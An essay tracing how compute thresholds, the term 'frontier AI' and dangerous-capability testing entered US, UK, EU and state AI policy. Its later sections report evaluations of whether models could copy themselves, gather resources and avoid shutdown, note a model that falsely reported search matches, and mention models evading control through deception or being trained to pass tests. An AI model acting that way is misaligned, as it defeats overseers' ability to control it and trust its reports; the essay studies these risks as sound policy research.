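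The rule defined the chips by their processing score and the rate at which they could exchange data with other chips. The score was a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The exchange rate matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 performed 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a version with the exchange rate cut to 400, which was legal. The department dropped the data-exchange limit when it updated the rule in October 2023. Regulators can write a rule more easily because compute is measurable, but manufacturers can also see exactly what to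 change to avoid it.

The staff moves are better evidence of influence than any citation. People who had published on AI chips held relevant government posts while the rule on AI chips was being written, much as arms controllers had joined Kennedy's administration. But the moves don't show who wrote which clause, and the rule departed from some of the published advice. In 2020 Khan and a CSET colleague, Carrick Flynn, had proposed that democracies restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to keep China dependent on them for advanced chips. The 2022 rule restricted the equipment but also cut off the best chips, which gave China a stronger reason to end that dependence. Officials may have had other advice, or Khan may have changed his mind.

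CSET had doubts about how far the idea could go. At an event in May 2023, its analyst Micah Musser presented a survey of more than 400 AI researchers and concluded that compute was not the "all-purpose lever" that policymakers wished for. Most researchers seemed to be held back more by a shortage of talent than by a lack of compute, and he thought the growth of compute in the largest models was slowing. Hwang, who had since been a fellow at CSET, moderated the discussion. The survey covered AI researchers in general, but the controls were aimed at the few organisations that train the largest models, for which chips are a much tighter constraint. In February 2024, Sastry and his co-authors still reported that the compute used to train the largest models was doubling every six months.

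### Would Washington have restricted chips anyway?

On a rival account, the US government would have restricted AI chips whatever anyone at Georgetown wrote. It had controlled exports of fast computers for decades, with limits based on performance, and was in growing conflict with China over semiconductors.

Hwang's own paper contains some of the best evidence that governments were intervening in the semiconductor industry before anyone had published much on compute governance. In 2014 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the industry by 2030, backed by $100 billion to $150 billion in public and private investment. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped sales of advanced processors to several sites connected with the Chinese supercomputer Tianhe-2, and it later blocked a Chinese fund from buying the American assets of Aixtron, a German maker of chipmaking equipment. The Trump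 administration blocked the sale of the American chip designer Lattice in 2017 and of the semiconductor company Xcerra in 2018.

The pressure continued after Hwang wrote. Between 2019 and 2020 the Commerce Department cut the Chinese company Huawei off from American technology and then from chips that foreign factories made with American equipment. Officials learned from this that they could control chips made in Taiwan. Three weeks before the October 2022 rule, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, a position an official could reach without having read anything about AI safety.

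The rival account explains well why there were chip controls at all, but it is weaker on their design. The earlier rules mostly covered whole computers and the military work that particular customers did with them. The 2022 rule singled out chips for AI data centres, made exceptions for consumer products such as gaming chips, and included the speed of communication between chips, which a regulator worried about large training runs would look at. CSET's researchers had spent two years explaining the difference. But the Commerce Department has its own engineers, and chip companies could have told it the same things.

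Research therefore probably had more influence on which chips the government restricted, and perhaps on when, than on whether it restricted any. Kingdon found the same pattern in health and transport. Only the government's drafting papers could show how much the specialists contributed. The rule also presented compute as a matter of military competition with a rival, so anyone who had hoped governments would use chips to make AI development safer saw them used for a different purpose.

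### From chips to models

Governing what people do with chips is a separate problem from governing the chips themselves. Miles Brundage and a large group of co-authors discussed it in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (April 2020). They asked how a developer could prove its claims about an AI system to an outsider who does not trust it. One of their answers was remote attestation, in which a secret key stored in protected hardware signs a measurement of the system so that someone elsewhere can check that the measurement is genuine. Brundage later became a primary author of the 2024 paper.

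*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a DeepMind language model, set out a full system for inspecting AI training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep enough records of each run to prove to an inspector that the snapshot came from the run it had declared. Governments would track the chip supply so that nobody could assemble a large secret stock. The system left out consumer devices and aimed to keep developers' data and models confidential, but it depended on technical problems that nobody had yet solved.

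Seven months later, on 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which took a much simpler approach. It required companies to report when they were training or planning to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Companies also had to report any computing cluster in a single data centre that had fast enough connections between its machines and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second.

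The order applied to clusters that could carry out a reportable training run in roughly a month. A cluster at the limit would need 10⁶ seconds, or eleven and a half days, to perform 10²⁶ operations at full speed. If only a third of its capacity did useful work, as OpenAI assumed in 2018, it would need about five weeks. According to Sastry and colleagues, no publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ operations by early 2024, and only one seemed to have passed the biological threshold.

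The order also covered foreign customers who rent American computers instead of buying chips. Cloud companies would have to report when such a customer trained a model above the threshold. Several papers had already proposed "know your customer" rules of this kind to close a gap in the 2022 controls. Sastry and colleagues, who include Heim and Janet Egan, point this out. Heim and Egan wrote some of those proposals, so the group is partly crediting its own work, but the dates support the claim. Buchanan was by then the White House's special adviser on AI, which gave the idea a plausible route into the order, but this doesn't establish who suggested it.

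European Union negotiators agreed on a compute threshold in December 2023, less than six weeks after Biden's order. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had not included one. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can change the threshold.

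European and American officials probably drew on the same researchers and the same data when they set their compute thresholds. There is little evidence that Europe copied America beyond the fact that the American threshold came first. The European threshold is ten times lower and has different consequences. Both are measured in FLOP, but AI researchers already used that unit to measure training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reports that a group of influential scholars in China has also advocated compute thresholds. A wish to hold China back can't explain their support, which suggests that thresholds on models appealed to people for reasons separate from the politics of chip exports.

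### Working out whether a model is over the line

Training compute is usually estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter first takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter then takes about twice as much work again, which triples the two operations to six. OpenAI used the same factors of two and three in 2018.

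Meta released its Llama 3.1 models in July 2024. The largest has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is nearly four times the European threshold and less than half the American one. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP with a model of this size. A smaller model in the same family, with 70 billion parameters, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the European presumption doesn't apply to it. This calculation can be done earlier than any test of what a model can do.

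### The dispute over thresholds

Training compute measures how much effort went into a model, but regulators care about how dangerous it is. Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, published the best-known criticism of compute thresholds in July 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as saying that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that thresholds written into law are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Better algorithms and data let developers build equally capable models with less compute every year, so a fixed threshold gradually stops identifying the models it was meant to cover.

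Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They first published the paper in May 2024, two months before Hooker's, and revised it in August, though people often present it as the reply to hers. They accept that compute is an imperfect measure, but think a threshold should serve as a first filter that picks out models for closer examination, as "one tool among many". They call the debate over whether capability thresholds would be better "misguided", because regulators can use both. They also suggest looking further into "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms. If a new method gets the same performance from half as many operations, each operation counts double. That would answer part of Hooker's complaint, but regulators would have to agree on how to measure the improvement, and the calculation would no longer be easy to do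 on paper.

How much an inaccurate threshold matters depends on what happens to a developer that crosses it. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish rules that limit what developers may do with AI from procedural rules, such as a duty to register a model. They agree that a ban based on compute would need careful cost-benefit analysis. But if a rule only requires registration, they argue, the worst result is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork, while the government learns who is building the largest models. This seems right for Biden's order, which mainly demanded reports. The argument seems weaker for the AI Act, because evaluating a model and reducing its risks costs much more than filling in a form.

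The number of companies affected will not stay small either. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, with more new models each year than the year before. A regulator who planned to examine a handful of models closely would have to hire many more people or raise the threshold.

Compute used after training causes the opposite problem. A developer can have a model reason at length before it answers, or have it produce many answers and pick the best. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 1,000-token answer from the largest Llama model takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations, and one with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes a hundred times as many. The longer answer may solve problems that the short one gets wrong, but the model's training compute is the same. Developers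 began to sell models built for this kind of reasoning in late 2024, after all the main thresholds had been written. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists two further gaps. A developer can train a small model to imitate a large one, which takes far less compute than building the same ability from scratch, and fine-tuning a finished model typically needs less than 1 percent of the compute of its original training.

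Together, these trends mean that no compute threshold works well for regulators. A higher threshold covers fewer ordinary models but misses more small, capable ones, and a lower one does the reverse. Hooker's criticism has therefore become stronger since she made it, at least against laws that rely on training compute alone. Heim and Koessler's filter can still be useful, because the most capable models each year usually take a great deal of compute to train. But it depends much more than it did in 2023 on the other tools they wanted to use with it.

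### After the revocation

American policy changed in 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January, when the reporting duty was less than fifteen months old. Casper and colleagues noted that the revocation might also permanently stall the Commerce Department's proposal for a more detailed reporting rule. In its last days the Biden administration had published an AI diffusion rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips in most of the world and for exporting the parameters of some models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. In December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, which is much more powerful than the A100, to approved customers in China in return for a quarter of the revenue.

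Chips nevertheless stayed on the agenda. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location, and a version followed in the House of Representatives. In July, Trump's AI Action Plan recommended that the government explore location checks to keep advanced chips from adversaries. The idea resembles the hardware research of 2020 and 2023. It also appears in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) by O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, who held a workshop on how chips could report a cluster's location and the amount of compute in a training run. The politicians proposed verifying location but not training runs, because they wanted to catch smugglers. Concern about smuggling might have led them to the same proposal without the research, since companies have long tracked valuable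 goods.

Thresholds on models have lasted better in legislation than in executive orders. The AI Act still uses 10²⁵ FLOP, and California and New York have written 10²⁶ into state laws on frontier models. The state legislators chose the same number as an executive order that was no longer in force or was about to end, which is fairly good evidence that the idea no longer depended on the order. It is also a good example of the creep that Weiss described, because a White House official picked a figure that no known model had reached and it became the default within two years.

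A report on AI trends from CNAS, a defence think tank in Washington, is one example of how such figures circulate. It relies on data from the research group Epoch. Its author thanks Epoch, Heim and two of the people behind OpenAI's 2018 analysis, and hopes that the report will "further expose policymakers to their insights". Someone in Congress who reads it will find seven years of compute research in one document, but may well remember only that large models are the ones above 10²⁶.

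So the concept has outlived most of the American federal instruments built on it. It is harder to say how much credit researchers deserve for that, because the facts Hwang pointed to in 2018 are still true. A few companies still make the best chips, and a government that wanted to influence AI would probably notice this without help. The thresholds on models owe more to research, since someone first had to work out how to count the operations in a training run and persuade others that the total was worth knowing.

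## How did "frontier AI" become an official term?

Since 2023, people writing rules for AI models above a compute threshold have mostly called them "frontier" models. In March of that year the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, which received its first funding in April. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and in November the European Union and 28 countries agreed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. In 2025 California made "frontier model" a legal category. The people involved left dated documents at almost every step, but they still disagree about whether researchers or companies brought the term into official use.

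### Neutral uses before 2023

In October 2023, the linguist Brigitte Nerlich looked for the phrase's origins and published her findings in *Frontier AI* (2023), on the blog Making Science Public. The Oxford English Dictionary had no entry for "frontier AI", but it defined the adjective "frontier" as "pioneering, innovative", with a 1955 example about guided missiles. Its other example, from 2018, listed artificial intelligence alongside blockchain and biometrics as technologies that could help with health and development.

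Nerlich then searched the news database Nexis from 2006 onwards. Most of the hits were irrelevant because journalists called AI the next or the final frontier. She found the phrase itself from around 2018, often in Chinese sources. In March 2018 *China Daily* quoted China's science minister, Wan Gang, as saying the country would train experts to tackle "key and frontier AI-related science issues". A month later *CIO Magazine* described China as the leader in "frontier AI research such as deep learning". In Scopus, a database of academic articles, she found nine results for "frontier AI" and three for "frontier artificial intelligence". The earliest in each group was a 2019 paper by Chinese researchers, one on medicine and the other on finance. The medical paper discussed ethical problems, but in all these examples the phrase referred to new AI research rather than a class of dangerous models.

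The Chinese examples probably don't mean that the British term came from China. Chinese officials often use the word *qianyan*, which translators render as "frontier" or "cutting-edge", and in Wan's sentence "frontier" describes the science issues rather than the AI. Nerlich wrote that the Chinese uses needed more research. Neither database covers the internal documents and conversations in which AI researchers may have developed their own usage. But Nerlich's search does show that people had used the phrase for about five years without implying danger.

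### Five definitions in four months

The British government was already using the word "frontier" in June 2023, when it announced an AI safety summit. The summit would consider the risks of AI, "including frontier systems", as Inquirer Technology reported in *Britain to host first global summit on artificial intelligence safety* (2023).

On 6 July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) followed with a careful definition and proposed rules for the models it covered. A frontier model was a highly capable foundation model that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Foundation models are trained on broad data, and developers can adapt them to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities were helping a non-expert make a new biological or chemical weapon, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, carrying out catastrophic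 cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

Anderljung and his co-authors chose the word "could" because many of the precautions they wanted would have to start before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous. They did not think the models then on the market had reached this level, but advised regulators to assume that the next generation might. They also excluded narrow models, such as a drug-discovery system that had produced more than 40,000 candidates when another group asked it for the most toxic molecules it could find. They thought more targeted laws would suit such a system better, since people who train a model to find poisons can foresee the harm.

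"Frontier AI Regulation" gave three reasons for treating frontier models separately: dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and models can spread quickly through theft or open publication. It called for safety standards, a duty to register and report, and some means of enforcement, possibly including licences. It acknowledged that its definition was "lacking in sufficient precision to be used for regulatory purposes" and suggested starting with models trained with a very large amount of compute. A footnote mentions 10²⁶ operations.

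Anderljung, Schuett and Trager summarised the paper on 10 July in a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), with a slightly different definition. On 26 July Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Their joint announcement, published as Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, defined frontier models by comparison with other models and left danger out of the definition. In *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, the *Fortune* reporter Confino (2023) suggested that the Forum might be "the first true A.I. lobby".

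The British taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. In its first progress report, it attributed the new name to the "potentially significant frontier risks" of more capable systems (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). The trade publication UKTN, in *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands* (2023), quoted the definition that came with the name. A month later, in a paper on the risks of frontier AI, the Government Office for Science used a different definition, which it called "the government's chosen definition" (GO-Science, 2023).

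| Date in 2023 | Who used the definition | What sets a frontier model apart |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | Anderljung and colleagues | "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety" |
| 10 July | Anderljung, Schuett and Trager | "dangerous capabilities that are sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security" |
| 26 July | Frontier Model Forum | "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" |
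| 7 September | Frontier AI Taskforce | the same words as on 10 July |
| October | GO-Science | "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" |

The September definition repeats all twenty words of GovAI's, so someone in government almost certainly copied them from the post or from a text that both used. The paper and the taskforce also had people in common. The progress report that announced the new name also announced that Divya Siddarth, one of the paper's 24 authors, would join the taskforce on secondment. Jade Leung, one of the paper's six lead authors, moved there from OpenAI later that autumn.

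Copying the paper's definition doesn't show that the government was persuaded by the paper, and the taskforce had started to change its purpose before the paper came out. In April, the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* described investment in national AI capabilities and better public services, with safety as one aim among several. In June, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* put "vital AI safety research" first. The researchers therefore supplied words for a change that ministers had already begun. They may have influenced ministers earlier, through meetings and advice, but a paper from July can't be evidence of that.

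The October definition is closer to the companies'. Read literally, the Forum's version excludes the best existing models, because a model can't exceed a group that includes it. The government's "match or exceed" fixes this. GO-Science still wrote that frontier systems can have dangerous capabilities, but no longer made this part of the definition. The new wording was also more practical, because an official can more easily compare a model's performance with its rivals' than establish that the model might help someone make a weapon.

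CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* describes two kinds of definition the government had to choose between. If the frontier is defined by danger, the threshold stays fixed, and models far behind the best eventually cross it. A definition based on capability moves as the field advances, which fits the ordinary meaning of "frontier" but means that dangerous models can fall outside it as better ones appear. This second kind can be "thin", covering only models with unprecedented abilities, or "thicker", also covering some that lag a little behind.

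### The Bletchley summit

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Ministers had told Parliament in September that it had five objectives, the first being "a shared understanding of the risks posed by frontier AI", according to the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). The others covered international cooperation, measures for companies, joint research, and the good uses of safe AI. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) narrowed the risks to misuse, for example in biological attacks or cyberattacks, and loss of control over advanced systems that fail to follow human intentions.

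The law firm Bristows, in *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI*, wrote that much of this focus drew on the July paper. The summit's two categories match dangers that Anderljung and his co-authors had listed. But the government had announced a summit on AI risks a month before the paper appeared, so at most the paper influenced how officials described the subject. The match is also incomplete, since neither category mentions disinformation, one of the paper's four main examples.

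The Bletchley Declaration used the comparative definition of frontier AI, which covers models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. It also included narrow AI systems that could cause harm, which Anderljung and his co-authors had excluded. The signatories, including the United States and China, committed to no specific rules. They mainly agreed that the risks of frontier AI deserved attention, which counts as agenda-setting but not adoption under the definitions used here.

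### Researchers or companies?

On 16 October 2023 the British government announced the summit's agenda. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, replied that the government had "let the AI industry set the agenda", that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI", and that the risks under discussion were "mostly imaginary". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher at Cambridge, asked for a source and said the first proper definition he could find came from the July paper, which had "a few OpenAI coauthors, but predominantly others". This exchange led Nerlich to trace the phrase.

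Her results contradict the claim that OpenAI coined the words, but it is harder to say who gave the term its newer sense. Some of the paper's authors later wrote in Lawfare that they had "introduced the term" for highly capable foundation models that could be dangerous. Eight of the 24 authors listed an AI company or its research lab as an affiliation, and four of those listed OpenAI. A ninth, Yonadav Shavit, worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. So Ó hÉigeartaigh was right about the majority. But three of the six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and OpenAI published *Frontier AI regulation* on its own website the same day.

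The paper's recommendations don't settle whether it favoured the companies that employed some of its authors. It said that self-regulation would probably be insufficient and discussed licences and outside scrutiny, which would have burdened those companies. But an established company can meet licensing requirements more easily than a newcomer can. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager expected that frontier models would cost hundreds of millions of dollars in compute, so the rules would affect only a handful of companies. They listed regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests, as an open problem, and called readers' suspicion of the company co-authors "healthy".

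Stilgoe's broader charge could be true even if he was wrong about the word. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May, two weeks before the government announced the summit. The companies also promised the taskforce the access to their models that it needed to do its work. But the taskforce argued that a neutral body had to test the models, because otherwise the companies would be "marking their own homework". Officials whom the industry had simply captured would have had little reason to make that argument.

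Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, looked for the industry's influence more systematically. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities, think tanks and campaign groups, mostly in the United States. In 15 of the interviews, the experts named agenda-setting as an important way the industry affects AI policy. They named direct advocacy in 13, influence through academics in 10, and control over the information officials receive in 9.

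The interviewees gave examples of companies telling officials that regulation would make America lose its race with China, drawing attention to chatbots and away from surveillance, and publishing voluntary safety policies that then became the starting point for regulation. None of these examples concerned the word "frontier". Most interviewees feared that companies would get weak rules or none at all, and only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors. The study therefore fits poorly with the theory that companies promoted "frontier AI" because they wanted to be licensed, though it fits the theory that they wanted to choose the subject of debate.

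Interviews like these are useful because most lobbying happens in private, and people who work near it see things that never reach the public record. But the count of 15 out of 17 measures how many of the experts believed in the influence, not how strong it was. Wei and his co-authors did not select the experts at random and invited nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They also showed the interviewees a table of mechanisms that included agenda-setting, and people recognise an item on a list more readily than they think of it themselves. The questions concerned only the industry, so the answers can't show whether companies had more influence than researchers or charitable funders. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American policy.

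There may be no clear answer to whether governance researchers or AI companies gave the term its newer meaning. The paper's OpenAI authors were both governance researchers and company employees, and a reader can't tell which role produced a given sentence. It seems fair to credit a network that included both groups for the newer meaning, and the British government for making the term official.

### Did the term draw attention away from present harms?

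Many critics cared more about what the term left out than about who chose it. The day before the summit, Stilgoe and others were due to hold a fringe event on issues such as policing, workers' rights, privacy and the climate. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, whom Nerlich quotes, argued that looking for risks that might never exist distracts people from AI systems in policing and hiring that are already inaccurate and prejudiced. Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues later complained that advances in capability and safety tests had taken up "much of the oxygen" at Bletchley. They would rather have discussed who controls the technology and who benefits from it.

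Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this objection in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), using three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more in any case. This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that more concern about one risk means less about another.

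The experiments are weaker evidence about governments, because a minister at a two-day summit has to leave something out, while a newspaper reader can worry about two things at once. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), shows how the term can narrow a document's scope. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for advice on generative AI. The group understood his request to be mainly about frontier models, and its report does not cover jobs or the environmental effects of data centres. But the report also mentions a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms and a Utah law that requires chatbots to identify themselves, so state legislators were still working on present harms. To show that frontier AI displaced present harms, a critic would need to find bills or inquiries that officials dropped or delayed because of it. Neither the experiments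 nor the critics' statements about Bletchley provide such an example.

### From an official word to a legal category

The first American rules on these models did not use "frontier" as the term for what they regulated. Biden's executive order of October 2023 regulated a "dual-use foundation model", and a California bill of 2024 regulated a "covered model" even though its title contained the word "frontier", according to LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. The concept was much the same, however. The order covered models that might help non-experts make weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Anderljung and his co-authors had written "through means of deception and obfuscation", and the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations also appears in a footnote to their paper. These similarities suggest borrowing,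 but the paper was still being revised until 7 November 2023, a week after Biden signed the order, so a historian would have to compare the order with the July version to confirm it.

Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill and commissioned the California report, which appeared in June 2025. Three of the 2023 authors (Anderljung, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield) reviewed the draft. Bommasani and colleagues defined frontier models as the most capable foundation models, without mentioning danger. They advised legislators to choose thresholds that fit each rule's purpose and to provide a way to change the thresholds or replace the measure they use.

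Three months later, California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which split the 2023 idea into separate tests. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer", which has the heaviest duties, is a company that has trained such a model and has annual revenue above $500 million. A "catastrophic risk" is a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A state department must also recommend each year whether to update the first two definitions, much as the report had advised.

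The report and the California statute can classify the same model differently. Bommasani and his co-authors called Meta's Llama 3.3 a frontier model in March 2025. Llama 3.3 is the same size as the smaller Llama 3.1 model and was trained with roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixteenth of the statute's threshold for a frontier model.

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53. That version's main threshold required both 10²⁶ operations and a training cost above $100 million, and the bill separately covered some models trained to imitate a frontier model. Later amendments moved it closer to California's law and added the same $500 million revenue threshold. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) grouped both laws with Illinois's SB 315 and stated that "a meaningful consensus has emerged" on the core of frontier regulation. It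 asked Congress to turn the common requirements into a federal law that would override state laws on the same risks. The agreement among the states is real, but OpenAI has an interest in a single set of rules that it already expects to meet, and it cites the agreement to argue for them.

OpenAI's list of risks also shows how the concerns discussed under the name "frontier AI" have changed since 2023. Like the July paper, it includes cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. But it replaces disinformation with "recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the development of more AI.

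### "Systemic risk" and "super intelligence"

European legislators used a different term. Anderljung and his co-authors had avoided "general-purpose AI" because the EU was already using it in the draft AI Act. The final Act kept that term and singled out general-purpose models with "systemic risk", an expression the EU had used in its 2022 law on large online platforms. Under the Act, such risks come from models with high-impact capabilities, which it defines as capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The British government had used the same three words to define frontier AI in October 2023. The EU may have borrowed the phrase, or it may have just been an obvious way to describe the best models, since three common words are much weaker evidence of copying than GovAI's twenty.

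"Systemic risk" is also broader, because it includes damage to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, which critics of Bletchley had wanted governments to discuss. The difference has been smaller in practice. The code of practice that accompanies the Act, published in July 2025, names four risks that developers must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Three were also on the summit's list.

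In September 2026 the White House began to favour another term, "super intelligence". On 29 September President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. A few days earlier the American government had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to *The Express Tribune*.

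Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people, so the new term compares models with humans, whereas "frontier" compares them with each other. That could make it harder to decide which models are covered, since people disagree about whether any system is superintelligent yet. The measures changed less than the name. The accord provides for internal controls and an outside auditor, and Anderljung and his co-authors had recommended external scrutiny in 2023. "Frontier" also remains in use. Britain's AI Security Institute, which grew out of the taskforce, publishes its findings as the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and companies in California still have to work out whether they are frontier developers, regardless of the term the president uses.

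## How did tests for dangerous capabilities become policy?

A compute threshold can identify a model before its training ends, but someone still has to test what the model can do. In 2021 two researchers proposed that governments routinely measure AI systems. By 2025 the European Union had a law requiring developers to test their most capable models, and a code of practice that tells them when to hold one back. Several people who wrote the early papers also advised companies or worked for governments, so the spread of this idea is easier to trace than that of "frontier AI". It is harder to tell what companies and governments took from it, because an organisation can adopt a test without accepting what researchers said should follow a bad result.

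### A proposal for routine measurement

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that governments used regular statistics to manage the economy but learned about AI by convening experts whenever something surprised them. They wanted governments to have their own staff and tools for measuring AI, starting with small pilot projects. One precedent they cited was a study by NIST, the American standards agency, which had tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that many worked less well for some demographic groups. They proposed running such audits continuously.

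Most of their examples concerned bias, reliability and national competitiveness, although they also hoped for early warning of abilities with military importance. A footnote limited the plan to products on the market, so governments would learn only what an ordinary customer could, without privileged access to a company's systems. The tests that later entered policy look for catastrophic abilities, often before release, and need that access. The 2021 paper is therefore more a forerunner of public institutes that employ people to test AI than of the tests themselves.

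Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would probably fund their own measurement schemes, designed around narrow commercial interests.

### Testing whether a model could copy itself

The first well-known tests came from ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit in California. The team became an independent organisation called METR in December 2023. Its head, Beth Barnes, explained the work in a talk in early 2023, transcribed in *Safety evaluations and standards for AI* (Barnes, 2023). The team wanted to know whether people could get a model to copy itself to new computers, acquire money and other resources, and avoid being shut down. Barnes chose this ability because many routes to catastrophe seemed to involve it.

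The testers connected a language model to a program that let it run commands on a server, then gave it pieces of the larger job. In one task, text-davinci-003, then among OpenAI's most capable public models, had to improve the program it was running on. It divided the work sensibly and searched the right file, but when the search found nothing, it reported matches and summarized them. In other attempts it deleted files it needed to keep running. Barnes thought extra training would not be enough to fix this model, but she could imagine a later one succeeding.

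OpenAI then let the team test several versions of GPT-4 before the model's release in March 2023. According to OpenAI, the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further). Barnes's threshold had included what a model could do after fine-tuning, so the test was weaker than the one she had described. Convergence Analysis (2024), a review of AI regulation, describes a fuller pilot that the team later published. The pilot tested four agents, three built on GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, on twelve tasks. All four found a password stored on a computer, but none tricked a university student into giving up login details, and one researched the wrong person. The team concluded that the agents were far from able to survive on their own.

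Nobody had yet decided what should happen if the test results were worse. Asterisk asked Barnes, in the interview *Crash Testing GPT-4*, when she would tell a company not to release a model, and she answered, "We're still thinking about how exactly this will work". But she did have a plan for turning tests into law. In the 2023 talk, she proposed writing good standards before governments became heavily involved, getting "some friendly labs" to sign up, and then asking officials to make the standards mandatory. Researchers often describe their influence only after a policy has passed, but Barnes laid out her plan before most of the events took place.

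### From results to decisions

In May 2023, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues proposed two kinds of test in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. The first checks whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and the second, called alignment evaluation, checks whether it tends to use its capabilities harmfully. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including breaking into computer systems, manipulating people, helping to build weapons, and spreading to other machines. As a rule of thumb, they advised treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued harmful aims itself.

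If test results are worrying enough, a developer should delay a training run or pause one already under way. The developer could then study the problem, change the training method or settle for a weaker model. Shevlane and his co-authors also suggested that policymakers track dangerous capabilities through formal reporting, pay for outside testing, require external audits, and write the tests into the regulation of AI deployment.

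The researchers acknowledged that the tests had weaknesses. Testers cannot look for a danger that nobody has thought of. Companies might train models to pass, much as Volkswagen designed cars to pass emissions tests. People might also trust a good result too much and release a risky model.

Thirteen of the paper's 21 authors worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. The authors included Whittlestone, Clark and Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center. So by the time governments became interested, the leading companies already had staff who had publicly endorsed pausing over a test result. Their endorsement was not the companies' own, and the paper did not bind the companies.

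### How an if-then commitment works

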